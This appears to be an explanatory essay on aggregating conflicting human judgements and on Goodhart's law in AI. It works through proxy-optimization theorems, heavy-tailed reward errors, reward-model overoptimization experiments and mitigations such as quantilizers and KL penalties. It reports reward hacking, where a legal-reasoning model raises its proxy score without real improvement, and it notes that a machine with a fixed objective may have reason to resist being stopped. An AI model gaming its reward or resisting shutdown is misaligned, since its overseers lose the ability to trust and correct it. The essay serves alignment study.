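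If 600 people always want to help the youngest patient and 400 always want to help whoever has waited longest, a larger survey will measure the split more precisely but won't settle whom to help. An average can also hide such a split. In the population experiment, answers about 100,000 people at +70 averaged close to the midpoint of a seven-point scale, but their standard deviation was about 2, so many participants held clear and opposite views rather than being undecided.

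The Allais choices show what happens when each person's own judgements conflict. The difference in expected utility between A and B is 0.11u(1) − 0.10u(5) − 0.01u(0), and the difference between C and D is the same. A Bradley–Terry reward model must therefore predict that the same share of people will choose A over B as C over D. If 70% choose A and only 30% choose C, the best fit is 50% for both. The conflict then looks like indifference, as it did with Arrhenius's four populations, and asking more people doesn't change this.

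Comparing how often people make each inconsistent pair of choices helps to tell noise from contradiction. Someone who truly prefers B and D, but answers each question wrongly 15% of the time, will choose A and D on about 13% of occasions and B and C equally often. If A and D turn up much more often than B and C, random mistakes of this kind can't explain the difference.

### Reflective equilibrium

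When a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case, Harsanyi would usually keep the principle, while many of his critics would keep the judgement. The philosopher John Rawls described a method called *reflective equilibrium* that gives neither a fixed priority. A person starts with the judgements they are most confident about, looks for principles that would explain them, and works out what those principles imply about other cases. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, they revise whichever they find less convincing, and they continue until nothing conflicts.

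Someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds may discover that they would also pay $80 to save 200,000. They may decide that every bird matters and that they had ignored the number, in which case they change the amounts. Or they may realize that they wanted to contribute a fair share to a good cause, in which case the amounts can stay and it was a mistake to read them as a price per bird. The same answers can be an error or evidence that a formal definition of utility omits something the person values, and only the person's reasons can show which.

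*Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour* (Schönegger and Grodeck, 2022) reports an online experiment on population ethics in which participants endorsed general principles and then judged particular cases. When the two conflicted, participants could drop the principle, change the judgement or move on without changing either. They dropped principles significantly more often than they changed judgements, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants mostly did the reverse. The results don't contradict each other, because one study was about gambles for small sums and the other about whole populations. But together they count against any general rule that reflection leads people to keep their principles, or to keep their judgements about cases.

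Two people who apply the method to different starting judgements may each reach a consistent view and still disagree. A consistent view can also be wrong, since a slaveholder could make his principles and judgements fit together perfectly. The essay *Reflective Equilibrium* defends giving public opinion a modest role in the method, rather than leaving it to one thinker alone. That would help with a programmer's personal blind spots, but not with prejudices that nearly everyone shares.

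A designer who must fix an objective before everyone has finished reflecting can check which decisions depend on the unsettled judgements. Suppose a program compares policies that affect how many happy and unhappy people will live, with happiness and suffering equally intense. The surveys suggest that it takes anywhere from one to 100 happy lives to make up for one unhappy life. A policy that adds two unhappy people for every happy one is bad at every weight in that range, so the program can reject it even though the right weight is unknown. A policy that adds 20 happy people for every unhappy one is good at a weight of 1.6 or 3 but bad at 100. There is no settled public judgement on that policy, so the designer must either choose a weight and defend it or leave the comparison open and say who will decide.

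## How much harm an omitted value does once a formula is maximized

A designer who has to choose an objective before people agree on it will probably leave something out. How much this matters depends on the options the algorithm can choose from. The British liver program can only pick a name from a waiting list, so ignoring everything after the fifth year can at most put the wrong patient first. A program that searches millions of possible plans may find one in which the omitted value has almost disappeared.

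Economists know a version of this problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that judges its research by counting publications. At first the count encourages more research. Later the staff publish many variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. The count is a proxy, the formula that someone maximizes in place of what they value.

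### A budget with one value missing

Suppose an ambulance service has £10 million a year to divide between vehicles and training. If it spends x million on vehicles and y million on training, the true utility is ln x + ln y. Each extra million spent on either therefore does less good than the one before, and utility falls without limit as either amount approaches zero. The service can easily measure response times but not its crews' skill, so its planning program maximizes only ln x.

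At the start, the service spends £1 million on vehicles and £5 million on training, and leaves £4 million unspent.

| Vehicles (£ million) | Training (£ million) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

The program first spends the spare money, which doubles the true utility. After that, every extra pound for vehicles comes out of training. Once vehicles take more than about £9.47 million, the service is worse off than at the start. The last step in the table raises the proxy by only 0.10 and lowers the true utility by 4.50.

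The formula omits the same value in every row. A weak optimizer that finds only the obvious improvement stops near the second row, and its owner may conclude that the formula works. A strong optimizer keeps going for tiny gains in the proxy, and a manager who watches only the proxy sees steady progress.

### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this can happen with any incomplete proxy. Their model makes four assumptions:

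1. *Several values.* People care about a number of attributes of the world. Their utility is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
2. *Limited resources.* Raising any attribute costs something, and only states within the budget are possible. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level.
3. *An incomplete proxy.* The proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it lists, but it lists fewer attributes than people care about.
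4. *Complete optimization.* The machine keeps going until the proxy approaches its highest possible value, or grows without limit if it has none.

If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then raise the proxy by using the freed resources to increase a listed attribute, so the state would not be final.

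This need not be a disaster, because the lowest level of an attribute might be tolerable. The main theorem therefore requires that, for every level of utility u, the set of states that are within the budget and have a utility of at least u is *compact*, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either outside the budget or worse than u. Under this condition, maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility down to any level, however terrible, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

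The proof has three steps:

- Because the set is compact, one state in it has the highest proxy score of any state in the set.
- From that state, the machine can lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise a listed one. The new state is affordable and has a higher proxy score than anything in the set.
- The new state must therefore lie outside the set, where utility is below u. A machine whose proxy score keeps approaching the maximum eventually passes the set's best score and stays above it, so utility stays below u.

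Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the set is not compact for some u, a machine can maximize some incomplete proxy while true utility keeps returning to at least u.

The ambulance budget meets the conditions if we treat ln x and ln y as the two attributes, since both can fall without limit. True utility falls below −10 only when the program cuts training to less than about £4.50 a year. Further cuts at that point still raise the proxy, but only slightly.

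### When the loss stays bounded

The theorem depends on how far an omitted attribute can fall. Neth illustrates this with happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y, neither can go below 0, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20. A machine that maximizes only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If the world started at (3, 3), utility drops from 6 to about 4.25. If it started at (2, 2), utility rises from 4 to about 4.25, even though the machine neglects beauty completely.

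Compactness also excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If nothing can be worse than −1, for example, then every feasible state has a utility of at least −1, and the set of those states is unbounded, so it isn't compact. An outcome can be disastrous even when utility has a lower limit, so Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. A machine that settles on a final state will then leave the world worse than it is today. The condition requires only a ranking of states, which can be incomplete, so it avoids most disputes about how to put utility on a scale. It doesn't determine how long the decline takes or how bad the result is.

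Including an attribute with far too low a weight can do much less damage than omitting it. Suppose the ambulance program maximizes 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln y, which counts training one-ninth as much as vehicles. It spends £9 million on vehicles and £1 million on training, for a true utility of 2.20, and keeps that split however powerful it is. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, true utility ends at about −0.01, which is worse than the starting point, but it doesn't keep falling.

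Including every attribute people value doesn't guarantee a good outcome, however. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. If people would find a state terrible, and no attribute in it can rise unless another falls, then some proxy with all the right attributes leads there. For example, a restaurant program that values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction may still serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

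A proxy that closely agrees with people can still choose the worst outcome. In another example from Cross and colleagues, a program sets two railway switches, which gives four possible arrangements. People rate them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The program's ratings match people's for the first three, but it rates the crash at 1 and therefore chooses it. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but they do not prove that training is likely to produce one. They describe one of their constructions, a smooth utility function with a thin spike at the worst possible state, as not particularly natural.

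### Small errors and rare large ones

Even a proxy that includes everything people value can go wrong if its scores contain errors. A program that picks the highest-scoring options selects for both true value and error. Whether it gets mostly value or mostly error depends on how often very large errors occur.

Suppose the true benefit of treating each patient follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One program's scores contain errors that follow the same bell curve. Another program's scores are exact, except that one record in 1,000 contains a mistake that adds 20. Each program accepts only patients above a minimum score, and their average true benefit is as follows:

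| Minimum score | Benefit with ordinary errors | Benefit with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

The program with rare mistakes does better when the minimum is low, but nearly everyone it accepts has a faulty record when the minimum is 4. Someone who tested both programs with a low minimum would therefore buy the wrong one.

An error has *heavy tails* if the probability of large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light tails* otherwise. (The mistake of 20 has a fixed size, so it is not strictly heavy-tailed, but it has the same effect over this range.) *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves results for both kinds, under some further technical conditions. If the error is independent of true value and its tails are light enough, stricter selection keeps raising the average true value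 of the selected options, without limit if true value is unbounded. If the error's tails are heavy and much heavier than those of true value, that average falls back to the average for options chosen at random.

In that second case, strong optimization is useless rather than harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of the law. In the strong form, optimizing the measure makes things worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds that heavy-tailed errors can then produce the strong form. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that optimization stays useful if true value has heavier tails than the error.

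Independence is a strong assumption when values compete for resources. In the ambulance budget, the proxy's error is ln x − (ln x + ln y) = −ln y, so the error grows as the program cuts training. Light tails offer no protection when maximizing a formula diverts resources from what it omits.

### Experiments with reward models

Researchers can't easily measure how far a chatbot's reward score has drifted from what people want, because they would have to ask people about every answer. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced people with a large "gold" reward model. They used its judgements to train smaller proxy models, optimized a chatbot's answers against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

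They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, a number that is 0 when the new chatbot behaves exactly like the original and rises as their behaviour diverges. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the proxy model and its training data. With α = 3 and β = 1, for example, the true score peaks at about 7.4 when d is about 7.4, and is back to zero when d is about 20. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices without a separate reward model.

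More training data allows more optimization before the decline, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and let the proxy choose the best from groups of various sizes. Their theory implies that the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

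√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), then going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

For the smallest proxy trained on error-free choices, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. The broad pattern also held when the researchers added realistic noise that reversed about a third of the choices. A developer who permits more optimization without collecting far more data should therefore expect the gain to stop growing and perhaps reverse. These experiments use a model in place of people, so they show how well a proxy tracks another formula. They cannot measure the effect on any value that the gold model omits.

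*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a case from training a model for legal reasoning, in which the researchers could check the answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. The model had learned the surface features that the proxy rewarded. This is the weak form of Goodhart's law, because the optimization achieved almost nothing but did not make the reasoning much worse.

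### How much a designer would have to specify

Yudkowsky argued that human values are too complex to write down. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to calculate how much information a safe objective would need. They study a machine with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. A robot with an untrained controller falls over, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective rearranges the world to suit that objective. On their account, catastrophe happens when a machine competently pursues the wrong goal.

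Their lower bound includes the information the designer must provide to identify a safe outcome. That outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer must also cover many alternatives. If identifying one outcome takes 4 bits, and any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the objective must contain at least 4 million bits of information about what people want.

That is only half a megabyte, which any developer could provide. Marklund and colleagues think the real figures are vastly larger, perhaps terabytes for a single outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. But people's values do generalize, since someone who objects to one explosion will object to most others. They extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argue that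 such grouping is unlikely to solve the problem. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work, so how far values generalize is the main uncertainty in the result.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy that a machine can optimize only a little and do better than an uninformed machine. This holds as long as some of the harmless default behaviours are better than others.

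### Ways to limit maximization

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which Cross and colleagues recommend as an alternative to maximizing utility. It ranks the options by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. Suppose there are a million plans, and the one with the highest score is a disaster. A maximizer always picks it, while a quantilizer with q = 1% chooses at random among the top 10,000 plans and so has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it.

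Choosing at random from the proxy's top options usually misses the best plan when the proxy is right. The small risks also add up, and after 10,000 independent decisions the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Randomness also can't fix a proxy that is wrong about most of its top options. Suppose the ambulance service considers every way of spending its full £10 million, all equally likely. Choosing from the top 10% by the proxy gives an average true utility of about 1.3, and choosing from the top 1% gives about −1.0. Ignoring the proxy and choosing from the whole list gives 2.6.

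Chatbot developers often keep a model close to its original behaviour by subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL divergence from the original model. The original model learned from human writing, so staying near it rules out most strange behaviour. The penalty also limits real improvement. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a divergence of 2 allows a gain of at most 2 standard deviations of true reward, and doubling that limit takes four times the divergence. In the 2022 experiments, a penalty produced no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given divergence, so it did little more than stopping training earlier would have done.

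With heavy-tailed errors, keeping the trained model close to the original may not help at all. Suppose one in every million of a chatbot's replies mistakenly scores one million. If training raises that rate to one in 10,000, the average score rises by about 99, although the chatbot still behaves normally 99.99% of the time and the KL divergence is only about 0.0004. Kwa and colleagues prove that for heavy-tailed rewards the score can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. They tested two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails, which suggests that this failure is not yet common, but they warn that future rewards may be different.

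*Penalizing side effects.* A machine can do less damage if it must leave the omitted attributes alone. If the ambulance program may not change the £5 million for training, it raises spending on vehicles to £5 million and stops, which is the best possible result. This works only because training already had the right amount. If the service had been spending £1 million on each, the program would stop at £9 million for vehicles and £1 million for training, with a true utility of 2.20 instead of 3.22. The program would also need to know what to leave alone, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. A penalty on all change would avoid the need to specify them, but it would penalize desirable changes too.

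People can also revise the formula as they see its effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that it list the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of cost. At the start, an extra pound does more good in vehicles than in training, so the program should maximize vehicles. Once the service spends £5 million on each, an extra pound does equal good in either, and the program should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps like these improve true utility if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the machine can waste resources, only switching it off immediately guarantees against a loss.

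Neth objects that this method requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He suggests instead stopping the machine whenever things seem to be getting worse, then trying a better proxy. This requires knowing only the direction of change, but even that can be hard to judge. Cuts to training may not affect patients for years, and a bad flu season could make a good plan look like a failure. The machine must also let people stop it, and a fixed objective may give it a reason not to.

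### Whether current systems maximize a fixed utility

Sceptics accept the mathematics but doubt that it describes real AI systems. In an Alignment Newsletter discussion of the theorem, one contributor argues that maximizing expected utility is a poor model of what AI systems will be like by default. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. Developers usually stop training long before the reward reaches its maximum, then release the model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model does not explicitly optimize an outcome-based objective. They add that most known examples of programs exploiting a flawed reward are benign, and that developers can usually correct the objective afterwards.

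Mazeika and colleagues found consistent preferences in large language models, which is evidence against the sceptics' view. But the fitted utilities did not explain many of the models' answers to open questions, and a model can have consistent preferences without searching for extreme ways to satisfy them.

The evidence against the sceptics is stronger for training. Whatever the finished model does, training pushes it towards a higher score on a formula, and the legal-reasoning model shows that in 2026 this could still raise the score without improving the work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same pattern in training with reward models, in methods without a separate reward model, and in systems that select among a model's answers after training. These results show that the amount of optimization developers already use can raise a proxy score without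 achieving the proxy's purpose, though they don't show the unlimited loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

A system can also maximize a fixed formula even if the model inside it does not. Suppose an ambulance service asks a language model for 8,000 budget plans and adopts the one that scores highest on response times. The model may have no stable goals, but the service will still choose the plan that cuts training the most if that plan gives the fastest response. The harm depends on how extreme the plans are and on whether anyone reads the top-scoring plan before the service adopts it.
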